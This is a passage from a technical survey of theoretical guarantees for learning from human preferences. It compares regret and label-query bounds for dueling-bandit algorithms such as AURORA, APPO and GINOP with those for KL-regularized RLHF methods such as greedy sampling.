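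Under the Bradley-Terry model, the winner is the strongest opponent of every other option, so duels among the losers do not reduce the number of comparisons needed to identify it. The standard number of comparisons is already optimal up to logarithmic factors. This applies to any developer who trusts Bradley-Terry enough to fit a reward model with it.

Saad and colleagues also distinguish the average number of duels from the number that suffices in all but a fraction δ of runs. For very small δ, the second number can exceed the first by up to a factor of K. Their lower bound shows that this excess is unavoidable, because on some arrangements of the same gaps any correct procedure needs the larger number with probability at least δ. A labelling budget set at the average can therefore run out before the learner can name a winner with the required confidence.

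## Proofs for many prompts and large reward classes

A deployed assistant rarely receives the same request twice. If every round brings a new prompt, the learner will probably never show the same pair of responses again, so it cannot count how often one beats the other. It has to learn a reward function and use it on prompts that nobody has judged. Regret then also depends on how much a comparison on one prompt reveals about the others.

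Sekhari and colleagues study this setting with K candidate responses to each prompt. Both responses the learner picks count toward its regret, even in rounds when it does not ask for a comparison. The learner starts with a reward class, a set of possible reward functions, and the proofs assume that this set contains the true one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model no response beats another more than 73 percent of the time.

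### The uniform gap and the eluder dimension

The uniform gap is the smallest reward gap on any prompt the learner might see:

Δ = min over prompts x and inferior responses a of [r(x, best) − r(x, a)]

Sekhari and colleagues first assume that every prompt has a single best response and that the uniform gap Δ is above zero. A uniform gap of 0.2 means that, on every prompt, the best response beats each of the others at least 55 percent of the time.

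The eluder dimension measures how well a reward class generalizes. It is defined over items, each consisting of a prompt and a pair of responses. An item is new at precision ε if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on it, even though their squared differences on all earlier items add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension d is the length of the longest sequence in which every item is new at precision ε or some coarser precision.

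If the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, d is about that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Once the learner has seen enough different combinations of features, it can work out the rewards for the others. The opposite extreme is a class in which each function gives a reward of 1 to one response to one prompt and 0 to everything else. A learner that has seen no reward on 500,000 prompts still cannot rule out a reward on the next one. With a million prompts, twenty bits are enough to specify a function in this class, but the eluder dimension is close to a million. The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how long learning takes.

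Sekhari and colleagues list linear functions, generalized linear models and kernel methods as classes with a small eluder dimension. Their list does not include deep neural networks, which most developers use as reward models.

### AURORA step by step

The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, AURORA, goes through these steps in each round:

1. A regression routine proposes a reward function based on the answers so far. Any routine will do if its total log-loss stays close to that of the best function in the class.
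2. The learner collects the plausible functions. These are the functions whose squared differences from the earlier proposals, on the pairs that people have judged, add up to at most a threshold β.
3. It finds the highest-scoring response to the new prompt under each plausible function. These responses are the candidates.
4. If there is only one candidate, the learner shows it twice and does not ask for a comparison.
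5. If there are several, it draws two of them at random, asks a person to compare them and passes the answer to the regression routine.

The threshold β grows with the complexity of the class, for example with the logarithm of the number of functions in it. It is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function always remains plausible. When it does, a candidate response that is the only one left must be the best one, so rounds without a query add no regret.

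Suppose five plausible functions remain. For a new article, three rank summary A first and two rank summary B first, so the candidates are A and B. The learner doesn't show summary C, even if the five functions disagree widely about its reward, because none ranks it first. If later answers rule out the two functions that favour B, the learner can show A for this article without asking anyone.

The learner changes how it draws the two candidates during the process. In each round with a query, it computes the width, which is the largest disagreement between two plausible functions about the difference in reward between two candidates. The width is never smaller than a candidate's regret, because some plausible function ranks that candidate first and so disagrees with the true function about it by at least that regret. The running total of the widths is therefore an upper bound on the regret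 so far.

While this total is below √(KT/β), the learner draws every candidate with equal probability, which explores as much as possible. After that, it favours responses with higher estimated rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, it draws a response whose estimated reward is g below the current favourite's with probability 1/(K + γg), where γ = √(KT/β), and draws the favourite with the remaining probability. With three responses, γ = 100 and estimated gaps of 0.2 and 0.5, it draws the two lower-rated responses with probabilities of about 4 and 2 percent.

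The two draws are independent, so the learner sometimes asks a person to compare a response with itself, which provides no information. With two equally likely candidates, this happens in half of all queries. The query bound below includes these comparisons.

### AURORA's regret and query bounds

With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out logarithms, AURORA satisfies

regret ≤ min{ √(KTβ), K²β²d/Δ }

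queries ≤ min{ T, K³β³d²/Δ² }

without knowing Δ. An earlier algorithm by Saha and Krishnamurthy already had the worst-case rate, but it asks for a comparison in every round.

The gap-dependent part comes from a counting argument. Suppose the learner shows a pair on which two plausible functions disagree by more than w. Both functions are close to the earlier proposals, so their squared disagreements on earlier queries sum to at most 4β. If a group of earlier queries determines the functions' disagreement on this pair to within w, their squared disagreements on that group must sum to more than w². At most 4β/w² disjoint groups can meet this condition. By the definition of the eluder dimension, a group in which no pair is determined by the ones before it has at most d members. Pairs with disagreement above w can therefore appear at most about 4βd/w² times.

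The width is also at least Δ whenever the learner queries, because some plausible function then ranks a wrong response first, while the true best response is better by at least Δ. Setting w = Δ limits the number of informative queries to about βd/Δ². Rounds with a larger width w can each contribute up to w in regret but are rarer, and summing the regret over all widths gives a total of order βd/Δ.

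The powers of K come from the random draws. The counting argument applies to the pair the learner shows, but the width refers to the pair with the largest disagreement, which uniform draws may select only once in K² rounds. While the learner draws uniformly, the proof limits queries to about K²βd/Δ². If the learner switches to weighted draws, the proof assumes a query in every round, but a switch is possible only when T is at most of order K³β³d²/Δ². The final query bound therefore has higher powers of K, β and d. Sekhari and colleagues suspect that the dependence on d can be improved.

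The gap-dependent regret bound falls below the worst-case bound at the same number of rounds, K³β³d²/Δ². With K = 10 responses, d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, that is 2.5 million rounds for β = 1 and 2.5 billion for β = 10. Before then, the gap improves neither the regret bound nor the query bound.

The constants in the proof are larger still. For Bradley-Terry preferences and δ = 0.05, β is nearly 4,000 even without the term for the complexity of the class. With ten responses, the full worst-case bound exceeds the greatest possible loss until T reaches nearly 900 million. The theorem is useful for understanding how regret grows, but not for estimating how many labels a real project would need.

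### What the lower bounds cover

Sekhari and colleagues derive their lower bounds from those for ordinary bandits. Any dueling learner can solve an ordinary bandit problem by pulling its two chosen arms one after the other and treating the arm with the higher payoff as the winner, with ties broken by a coin toss. The lower bounds for ordinary bandits therefore also apply to dueling learners, including a worst-case regret of order √(KT).

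The second part of their main lower bound applies to any learner whose worst-case regret is of order √(KT). For every such learner, there is a problem with gap Δ = √(K/T) on which its regret is at least of order K/Δ and its number of queries is at least of order K/Δ². At that gap, which is about 0.003 with ten responses and a million rounds, K/Δ equals √(KT) and K/Δ² equals T. The two regret rates are therefore the same, and the only new fact is that the learner must query in a constant share of rounds on this hardest problem. The result doesn't rule out regret much lower than K/Δ at a larger gap, such as 0.2.

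The appendix rules this out. One of its lemmas covers every problem, whatever its gaps, for a learner with the same worst-case guarantee. If all the gaps are equal, the number of queries is at least of order

(K/Δ²) × log( Δ / (4√(K/T)) )

and the regret is at least Δ times as much, if the constant in the worst-case guarantee is 1. With ten responses and a million rounds, the logarithm becomes positive at a gap of about 0.013 and reaches 2.8 at a gap of 0.2. So the rates K/Δ and K/Δ² also hold well away from the hardest problem.

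An alternative theorem in the appendix drops the worst-case guarantee and instead assumes, as Komiyama and colleagues did, that regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. Then for any gap Δ there is a problem on which, once T is large enough, the regret is at least of order K/Δ and the number of queries is at least of order K/Δ². Together these results support the claim that AURORA's dependence on Δ and T is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

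They leave the other factors open, because the hard problems have only one prompt. With one prompt, the unknown function is a list of K rewards, so β and d both grow roughly in proportion to K. AURORA's gap-dependent regret bound is then K⁵/Δ, while the lower bound is K/Δ, which Versatile-DB nearly matches. For queries, AURORA's bound is K⁸/Δ² and the lower bound is K/Δ². It is unknown how much of this difference is necessary when there are many prompts.

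### APPO and its known gap

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) avoid the powers of K by assuming that each response's reward is a weighted sum of its d known features, with unknown weights. They also assume that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, not chosen by an adversary.

The APPO algorithm fits the weights to people's judgments so far by maximum likelihood. For each prompt, it picks one response uniformly at random as a reference. It estimates how much better every other response is than the reference, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and selects the response with the highest total. The uncertainty u of a pair shrinks as people judge more pairs that differ in the same features, and is about 1/√n after n such judgments.

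If u is at most a threshold Γ, the learner shows the pair without asking and leaves its estimates unchanged. Otherwise it draws the first response again, this time from its current policy, asks a person for a comparison, and updates both the weights and the policy. For any threshold, the number of queries is at most of order d/Γ², up to a logarithm. Setting Γ in proportion to Δ/√d gives the main theorem, which compares with AURORA's as follows:

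| | AURORA | APPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class | Any, with eluder dimension d | Linear in d features |
| Prompts | Any order, even adversarial | Independent draws |
| Responses that count toward regret | Both | Only the first |
| Gap-dependent regret | K²β²d/Δ | d²/Δ |
| Queries | K³β³d²/Δ² | d²/Δ² |
| Must know Δ | No | Yes |

The APPO bounds leave out two factors. The first is √(log K), which appears in the proof and stays modest even when the responses are whole texts. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, K is about 10^470 and the factor is about 33. AURORA's bounds contain K², which would be enormous here, so they are meaningful only for a short list of responses. The second factor missing from the APPO bounds is κ², which can be very large.

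Ji and colleagues count only the first response because they assume that a user takes the better of the two. But the second response is random in every round, even after the learner has stopped asking for comparisons. If both responses counted, as in the usual averaged regret, the loss would grow in proportion to T. For three summaries with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the random response alone would add 0.5 per round. A service could avoid most of this loss by showing a single response whenever it does not need a comparison.

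APPO's regret bound also does not grow with T, although the lower bounds for expected regret grow like log T. The two are compatible because APPO's bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, and in the remaining runs the learner may settle on wrong responses permanently. Keeping expected regret low requires δ to be about 1/T, which makes the factor log(1/δ) in APPO's bound about log T.

### What a wrong guess costs

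Suppose the developer does not know the gap and uses a guess Δ₀ to set the threshold Γ so that 2bΓ < Δ₀, where b is the confidence multiplier in the uncertainty bonus b × u. Ji and colleagues prove that the first response in an unqueried round loses at most 2bΓ, which is less than Δ₀. If the true gap is at least Δ₀, every inferior response loses at least Δ₀, so the first response must be the best one. This reasoning fails if the true gap is smaller than Δ₀.

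A case with one prompt and two responses shows how. Suppose A is better than B by 0.05, but the developer assumes a gap of 0.2. The learner asks about this pair until its uncertainty falls to the threshold Γ and then never asks again. By then its estimate is close to the true difference of 0.05, but the bonus is still almost 0.1. The random reference is A in half of all rounds. In those rounds, the learner estimates that B is 0.05 worse than A, adds the bonus, and selects B. Because it no longer asks, its estimates don't change, so it keeps repeating the mistake and loses about 25,000 over a million rounds.

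The loss grows linearly in T even though the learner's reward estimates are already accurate enough to identify which response is probably better. The learner still treats B as worth exploring but no longer collects the answers that would reduce its uncertainty.

Guessing too low a gap is safer than guessing too high, but it requires more labels. If the true gap is 0.2, a guess of 0.05 allows sixteen times as many queries as a correct guess and makes the regret bound four times as large. With a threshold of zero, the learner requests a label in every round, and its regret is of order d√T regardless of the gap.

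For intermediate values of the guess Δ₀, a larger guess reduces the number of labels but weakens the worst-case regret guarantee. Up to constants and logarithms, the same proof bounds regret by d²/Δ₀ + Δ₀T when nothing is known about the true gap, with at most d²/Δ₀² queries. If the team can collect comparisons in only one round out of a hundred, the guess has to be Δ₀ = 10d/√T, and the regret bound is about ten times d√T. No choice of Δ₀ gives both few queries and the √T guarantee.

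Ji and colleagues suggest finding the threshold by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best one. But each trial needs its own comparisons, and the theorem does not cover the search.

AURORA has no such threshold to tune. It stops collecting comparisons for a prompt once every plausible function gives the same best response, which happens sooner when the gap is larger. But it has to keep track of every plausible function, and Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work. APPO only needs a fitted set of weights and a matrix, and its language-model version, ADPO, still uses the fixed threshold.

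### Near-ties

The main objection to all of these gap-dependent bounds is that the uniform gap is practically zero in real use, because a language model can easily produce two summaries that differ only in one adjective. A single prompt like this makes the bounds uninformative for the other prompts too. Near-ties weaken APPO's theorem, but exact ties do not, because Ji and colleagues take the minimum only over responses that are worse than the best.

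Sekhari and colleagues answer this objection with a bound that doesn't assume a uniform gap. Let N(ε) be the number of rounds in which the prompt has a gap of at most ε. Without any change to the algorithm, AURORA's regret is at most of order

N(ε) × β + K²β²d/ε

for whichever ε makes this smallest, and its queries are at most of order

N(ε)² × β/K + K³β³d²/ε²

The worst-case limits √(KTβ) and T still apply as well. The learner does not need to know ε or how many near-ties there are.

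This reply works only if near-ties are rare. Once N(ε) exceeds √(KT/β), the term N(ε) × β exceeds the worst-case regret bound, and the first term in the query bound exceeds T. With ten responses, a million prompts and β = 1, this threshold is about 3,200 prompts, or 0.3 percent. If 1 percent of prompts have near-ties, the new bounds are no better than √(KTβ) regret and a query in every round. As T grows, the threshold becomes a smaller share of the prompts, so any fixed share of near-ties eventually cancels the benefit.

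The regret depends on how quickly near-ties become rarer as ε shrinks. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of prompts with a gap below ε is ε, and the best choice of ε gives a regret of order √T, the same as the worst case. If the share is ε², the regret falls to order T^(1/3). Sekhari and colleagues mention the Tsybakov noise condition, an assumption of this kind from classification theory.

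The bound is conservative because it treats a near-tie as if the learner could lose the maximum amount. The learner loses almost nothing by confusing two almost equally good summaries, but the same prompt may have a third, much worse candidate, and the proof does not separate the two kinds of mistake.

APPO's proof yields a better result here, although Ji and colleagues do not state it. In an unqueried round, the first response loses less than Δ₀, and it loses nothing unless the prompt's gap is below Δ₀. Total regret is therefore at most of order d²/Δ₀ + Δ₀ × N(Δ₀), while the number of queries remains d²/Δ₀². For a million prompts with 1 percent near-ties and Δ₀ = 0.2, the near-ties add at most 2,000. A developer with a linear reward model could set the threshold for typical prompts and accept small losses on the rest. The failure in the two-response example occurs when every prompt is a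 near-tie.

### Variance-aware bounds

Other authors refine the worst case without using gaps. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace the number of rounds by the total noise in people's answers. If the first response wins with probability p, the variance of the answer is σ² = p(1 − p). For linear rewards, their algorithm VACDB has a regret of order

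κd × √(sum of σ² over all rounds)

plus a term that does not grow with T. It estimates the variances from the data. In the worst case every variance is 1/4, and the bound grows like d√T. If every answer were perfectly predictable, the sum would be zero and only the fixed term would remain. (A strictly deterministic judge falls outside the theorem, which assumes a smooth curve from rewards to probabilities.)

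This should help most with preference data when comparisons are clear, because their variance is small. At a win probability of 0.95, the variance is about 0.05, a fifth of its maximum of 1/4. But a learner that is doing well shows few such pairs. It mostly compares good responses with each other, and these have similar rewards, so the win probability is close to one half and the variance is close to its maximum, even if readers would be happy with either response.

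Under Bradley-Terry, low regret implies high total variance. The averaged regret of a pair is at least half the difference between its two rewards. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average difference must shrink toward zero, and the average variance must approach 1/4. The bound then approaches half of κd√T, so it improves on the worst-case bound by at most a constant factor.

There is some room for improvement because the proof by Di and colleagues needs the variance only in rounds when the learner explores, and in those rounds the learner never compares a response with itself. However, the explored pairs increasingly consist of good responses with similar rewards.

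Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, extend the approach to rewards that a neural network learns and point out that the variance is largest when two responses are almost equally good. Their bound contains an additional term of order √(dT), so it keeps the √T rate even if all the variances are zero. The proof also requires a network whose width grows like T⁶, which would mean layers of about 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 rounds. T⁶ is still a large improvement on the T¹⁴ in earlier work on neural dueling bandits.

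### Removing κ from the leading term

Under Bradley-Terry, the variance p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic function where its value is p. Duels between responses with similar rewards are therefore the noisiest, but they are also the ones where a small change in reward changes the win probability most. The constant κ comes from the flattest part of the curve, where the rewards are far apart, and a good learner soon stops comparing such responses.

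Many earlier bounds apply this worst slope to every round. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list several algorithms for linear rewards with regret bounds of order κd√T. When rewards lie between −5 and 5, κ is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, the bound for d = 10 is then about 220 million after a million rounds, although regret cannot exceed 10 million by that point. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after almost 500 million rounds. AURORA has the same weakness because its β contains κ², but κ is only about 5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

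The algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, GINOP, has a regret of order

√( d' × log N × T / s ) + κΓ'

Here d' is a modified eluder dimension, N is the number of functions needed to approximate the reward class closely, and s is the slope at the optimal choice. When both responses shown are the best one, their rewards are equal, so the slope is 1/4 however wide the range of rewards. The leading term therefore no longer contains κ.

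The ordinary eluder dimension would have reintroduced κ into the regret bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues that, for generalized linear models, any such global measure must grow with κ. Ben Yahmed's group defines its own version, the locally sensitive eluder dimension, which accounts for the changing slope of the logistic function. They show that it adds no further dependence on κ for linear and kernel-based rewards.

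In each round GINOP fits a reward function by minimizing the log-loss and keeps all functions whose log-loss is close to the minimum. It then chooses both responses together, by maximizing

estimated reward of a + estimated reward of b + disagreement about their difference

The disagreement is the largest difference between any two plausible functions' predictions of r(a) − r(b). It is zero when a response is paired with itself. If the estimated rewards of summaries A and B are 2 and 1, showing A twice scores 4, while showing A and B scores 3 plus the disagreement. The learner therefore prefers to show A and B only if the disagreement exceeds 1. VACDB uses a similar rule for linear rewards.

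GINOP's bound has no factor of K, so it covers even very large or infinite sets of responses. In 2025, Saha and Schapire also proposed an algorithm for continuous action spaces, where a learner cannot try the options one by one.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude from their theorem that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. This applies to the leading term, but the remaining term κΓ', which grows more slowly with T, can dominate for a long time. Even if Γ' were only 1, κΓ' would be above 22,000 for the same range of rewards. With d' = 10 and log N = 10, the leading term would take more than a million rounds to reach that size. GINOP also uses a comparison in every round, and its leading term does not depend on the gap, so it improves the worst-case guarantee without reducing the number of labels on easy problems.

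## Proofs for objectives that penalize distance from a reference model

The bounds so far measure only loss in reward or preference, but developers of language models usually optimize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model before preference training. Under this objective, a learner can have logarithmic regret on every problem in a class, even if near-ties are common, and the proofs need no assumption about gaps.

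For a single prompt, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) × r(a) − (1/η) × KL(π, ref)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. A small η means a strong penalty. The policy that maximizes J has a simple form:

π*(a) = ref(a) × exp(η × r(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy, the regularized optimum, favours responses with high rewards but never drops a response that the reference model could write.

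### The loss from a small error

If a reference model produces responses A and B half the time each, and A's reward exceeds B's by g, the optimal policy for the regularized objective produces A with probability p = σ(ηg). For g = 1 and η = 1, p is about 0.73, so even the optimal policy produces B in about 27 percent of rounds.

The learner has only an estimate of the difference, g + e, and writes A with probability q = σ(η(g + e)). Substituting the formula for π* into J gives its loss exactly:

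J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) × KL(π, π*)

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses the same identity for tasks with several steps, where the divergences of the steps add up. For a small error e, two standard approximations turn it into a formula for the loss:

q − p ≈ η × p(1 − p) × e

KL(π, π*) ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

loss ≈ (η/2) × p(1 − p) × e²

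With g = 1 and η = 1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated difference causes a loss of about 0.001 per round, and an error of 0.01 causes a loss of about 0.00001. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the loss is at most ηe²/8 for any gap.

Without the penalty, the learner chooses the response with the higher estimated reward. An error of 0.1 doesn't change the choice if response A is better than response B by 1, but if A is better by only 0.05, the same error can flip the choice and the learner loses 0.05. In the worst case, the gap between the two responses is just below the error, so the loss is about as large as the error. Errors shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, so these losses add up to order √T over T rounds.

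The regularized loss depends on the squared error, which shrinks like 1/t. Suppose that in each round the learner draws one response from its policy and the other from the reference model. The two differ in half the rounds, so after t rounds the mean squared error of the estimated difference is about 2/(st), where s is the slope of the logistic function at g. For η = 1, s cancels with p(1 − p), and the loss in round t is very nearly 1/t. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the losses add up to about ln T, or 14.

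Near-ties do no harm here because the regularized optimum barely depends on which of two nearly equal responses is better. The learner also keeps receiving useful comparisons, since even the best policy still generates both responses.

### From sample sizes to logarithmic regret

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) already contains a bound of this type for multi-step tasks. The paper bounds the regularized loss by the squared error of the learner's value estimates, divided by the strength of the penalty.

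Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, applied the idea to language-model training. They asked how many samples a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the regularized optimum. Earlier analyses gave a number of order 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. They proved that, for a bounded range of rewards, order

max(η²D², η/ε) × log N

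is enough, where N measures the size of the reward class, as in GINOP's bound. The result covers both numerical ratings and comparisons. For η = 5 and ε = 0.001, η/ε is 5,000, while 1/ε² is a million.

The difficulty with this bound is that the coverage coefficient D² can be very large. D² is the largest ratio between two reward functions' squared disagreement on any one response and their average squared disagreement on the reference model's output. If two functions in the reward class differ only on a text that the reference model writes once in a billion times, D² is at least a billion. Language models can write a vast number of such texts, so D² is small only if reward functions that nearly agree on common responses also nearly agree on rare ones.

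In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhao, Ye and colleagues removed the coverage assumption. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, fits a reward function by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty to every response. It then uses the regularized optimum for these inflated rewards as its next policy. (It shares only its name with the older KL-UCB, whose rare large regrets Fan and Glynn analysed.) With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret on the regularized objective is of order

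η × d × log(NT/δ)

where d is a version of the eluder dimension that adds up the squared sizes of the surprises instead of counting them.

Previous proofs for the same objective bounded the regret by the sum of the bonuses, which is of order √T. They discarded a term involving the penalty because it could only lower the regret. Zhao and colleagues kept this term. The regularized loss is zero when the estimated rewards are correct and is never negative, so its slope there is zero and only squared errors remain. Because the bonuses keep the estimates above the true rewards, these errors can be measured under the learner's own policy, which generates its data.

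This result assumes that the learner observes a noisy numerical reward for each response. Zhao and colleagues chose this setting partly because developers of reasoning models can often check directly whether an answer is correct, and they expected the proof to extend to comparisons. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) extends it to Bradley-Terry preferences, again using bonuses for uncertainty. The paper is mainly about privacy, which is protected by randomly reversing each annotator's answer with a fixed probability before the learner sees it. If that probability is 27 percent, a hundred answers carry about as much information as 21 unaltered ones, but regret still grows logarithmically.

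### Greedy sampling

Bonuses are expensive to compute for large reward models because the learner has to find out how far all plausible functions disagree. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that they are unnecessary. In each round their algorithm goes through four steps:

1. It draws one response from its current policy and another from the reference model.
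2. A person compares the two.
3. The algorithm refits the rewards to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. It adopts the regularized optimum for the fitted rewards as its next policy, with no bonus.

The proof assumes independent prompts, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite reward class that contains the true function. Under Bradley-Terry, regret is then of order

exp(η) × d × log(NT/δ)

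with probability at least 1 − δ. In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can dismiss the best response after a few unlucky duels and never show it again. The penalty prevents this. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that the algorithm could adopt gives each response a probability between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its probability under the reference model. In the two-response example, it always writes each response at least 27 percent of the time at η = 1, and at least 0.7 percent of the time at η = 5.

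The same limit explains the exponential factor in the bound, which grows quickly as the penalty weakens. Published versions of the factor differ. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give it as η × exp(2η) in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, which is about 7 at η = 1 and 110,000 at η = 5.

How much this matters depends on how far training has to move the model. Suppose the reference model writes the best answer to some prompt once in a million attempts. At η = 5, the regularized optimum writes it at most 148 times in a million. For the optimum to write it at least half the time, η has to exceed 13, which puts η × exp(2η) above 3 × 10¹². The guarantee for greedy sampling is therefore useful mainly when training changes the reference model moderately. The bound for KL-UCB grows only in proportion to η, but it requires direct rewards and bonuses.

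In simulations with six responses and η = 1, Wu, Yang and colleagues found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with bonuses, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

Their regret counts only the response from the learned policy. The other response comes from the reference model in every round, however good the learned policy becomes. With a reward gap of 1 and η = 1, the reference model's value of J is about 0.12 below the optimum. If both responses counted equally, the reference model's responses would add about 0.06 per round, or 60,000 over a million rounds, to a total that otherwise grows like log T. The same problem arose with APPO's random reference responses.

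The eluder dimension d remains a weakness because nobody has shown it to be small for deep neural networks. The limit on probabilities suggests a proof that avoids d. Each past policy gave every response at least exp(−η) times its reference probability, so a function that fits the past comparisons must also fit well on the reference model's output. The next policy can raise a probability by at most a factor of exp(η), so the average squared error on its output is also small. With independent prompts, this argument requires no limit on how often the learner can be surprised. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* contains regret bounds of this kind, for both rewards and comparisons, that grow like a power of log T and do not involve d.

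### A final policy from existing comparisons

The squared loss also helps a team that has a fixed set of comparisons and wants only one good policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that a single maximum-likelihood fit is enough, again without any correction for uncertainty. Under Bradley-Terry, the final policy is within ε of the regularized optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of comparisons reaches

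6η × exp(2η + 1) × C × log(N/δ) / ε

Here C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference model, and equals 1 if the pairs came from that model. For a class of 1,000 reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 119,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 1.8 billion at η = 5. Wu, Thareja and colleagues also give a bound that falls as 1/n with n existing comparisons, and a matching lower bound for private labels. The corresponding guarantees without a penalty usually fall as 1/√n.

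### Preferences that form cycles

Bradley-Terry rewards cannot describe cyclic preferences, so Wu, Yang and colleagues also treat preferences as a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the chance that a person prefers its response, with a KL penalty on each player's policy. The target is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average after the penalties are included. If people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A with the same probability, and the reference model writes each response a third of the time, the equilibrium policy does too.

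The learner's loss in a round is the largest advantage any opponent could gain against its current policy, after the penalties. Greedy sampling again has regret of order exp(η) × d × log(NT/δ), where d and N now describe a class of preference functions. Previous bounds for this setting were of order √T. The algorithm must compute the equilibrium of the fitted game in every round, and the proof assumes that it can.

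Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, asked whether these fast rates depend on the KL penalty. In their model, each response has a known list of d features φ, and the chance that response i beats response j is

P(i, j) = σ(φ(i)ᵀ Θ φ(j))

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the expression in brackets. Two features are enough for preferences to form a cycle. If responses A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, a suitable Θ makes each beat the next with probability 0.73.

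The penalty can be any strongly convex function of the policy, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. Examples include KL, the chi-squared divergence, and the Tsallis entropy that Versatile-DB uses for exploration. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any such penalty, the loss of the greedy policy is at most of order η times the squared error in the estimate of Θ.

Their proof has three steps. If both players used the learner's policy, errors in Θ would cancel, because overestimating one side's chance of winning means underestimating the other's by the same amount. The first-order effect of an error is therefore proportional to the distance between the learner's policy and that of its strongest opponent. Strong convexity then limits the square of this distance to order η times the loss X. If ε is the size of the estimation error, the result is, without constants,

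X ≤ ε × √(ηX) + ε²

The loss appears on both sides, as in the self-bounding argument for Tsallis-INF, and solving for it gives X of order ηε² when η is at least 1.

Lee and colleagues also need the learner to have an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. A constant C_min, which is at most 1/d, measures how much they vary in the weakest direction. In every round one response comes from the greedy policy and the other from the exploration policy, and once more only the first counts toward regret. For logistic preferences and sufficiently many rounds, the regret is at most the smaller of two terms. Leaving out constants, the curvature constant κ and the strength of the penalty's convexity, these are

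η × d⁴ × (log T)² / C_min

and

d² × √(T / C_min) × log T

The coverage assumption replaces the exponential factor. Lee and colleagues calculate that the corresponding factor for Wu, Yang and colleagues' method is exp(9η) in this model, or about 8,000 at η = 1 and 3 × 10¹⁹ at η = 5. But the bound grows steeply with d. With ten features, C_min = 0.1 and η = 1, both terms exceed a million after a million rounds, which is more than the learner can lose in total, since it loses at most 1 per round.

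For problems with many features, Lee and colleagues analyse a simpler procedure, which explores for n rounds and then uses one fixed policy for the rest. Exploration adds regret of order n. The squared-error bound then limits the loss in each later round to order η/n, so the total is smallest when n is about √(ηT), which gives regret of order √(ηrT)/C_min², up to logarithmic factors. Here r is half the highest rank that Θ can have, so r = 1 in the circle example. If the bound did not square the error, the loss per round would be of order 1/√n and the best total would be of order T^(2/3). The procedure also needs no comparisons after the first √(ηT) or so rounds, whereas greedy sampling needs one in every round.

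### When the penalty is weak

As η grows without limit, the penalty disappears and regret must again follow the ordinary √T rate. Lee and colleagues' bound covers this case because the second of its two terms does not contain η, while the exponential bounds for greedy sampling become useless. Considering only the dependence on T, the second term determines the bound once η exceeds about √T / log T.

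Ji, Zhao and colleagues work out the transition more precisely for K options with direct rewards. They use KL-UCB with a bonus based on how often the learner has chosen each option. Apart from logarithms of K and of the error probability, its regret has the following bounds, which hold with high probability:

| Penalty | Upper bound | Lower bound for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| η ≤ √(T/K) | ηK × (log T)² | ηK × log(T / (η²K)) |
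| η ≥ √(T/K) | √(KT × log T) | √(KT) |

For the first row, suppose the policy chooses an option with probability p. After t rounds the learner has tried it about pt times, so its squared error is about 1/(pt). The loss weights this error by p, so each option contributes about 1/t, however rare it is. The total over K options and T rounds is of order ηK log T. The second logarithm in the upper bound comes from the bonuses, which must be wide enough to hold in all rounds at once. Ji, Zhao and colleagues suspect that a bound on expected regret could avoid this extra logarithm.

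The usual hard problems, in which one option is slightly better than the others, give too small a lower bound. Misjudging a gap of √(K/T) adds only about η/T to the regret per round, because the optimal policy rarely chooses the better option. The total over T rounds is of order η, without the factor K. Ji, Zhao and colleagues instead use problems in which half of the options lie slightly above or below the rest, so that the learner makes many small mistakes at once.

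With ten options and a million rounds, the boundary η = √(T/K) is 316. However, because of the logarithms in the upper bounds, the √T bound is the smaller one once η reaches about 6. In simulations with four options, Ji, Zhao and colleagues searched for the gap with the highest regret at each η. That regret grew like √T without a penalty, but with one its growth slowed over time, most strongly at small η.

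For a team that wants one final policy, the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper shows the same transition. At small ε, any learner needs at least order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

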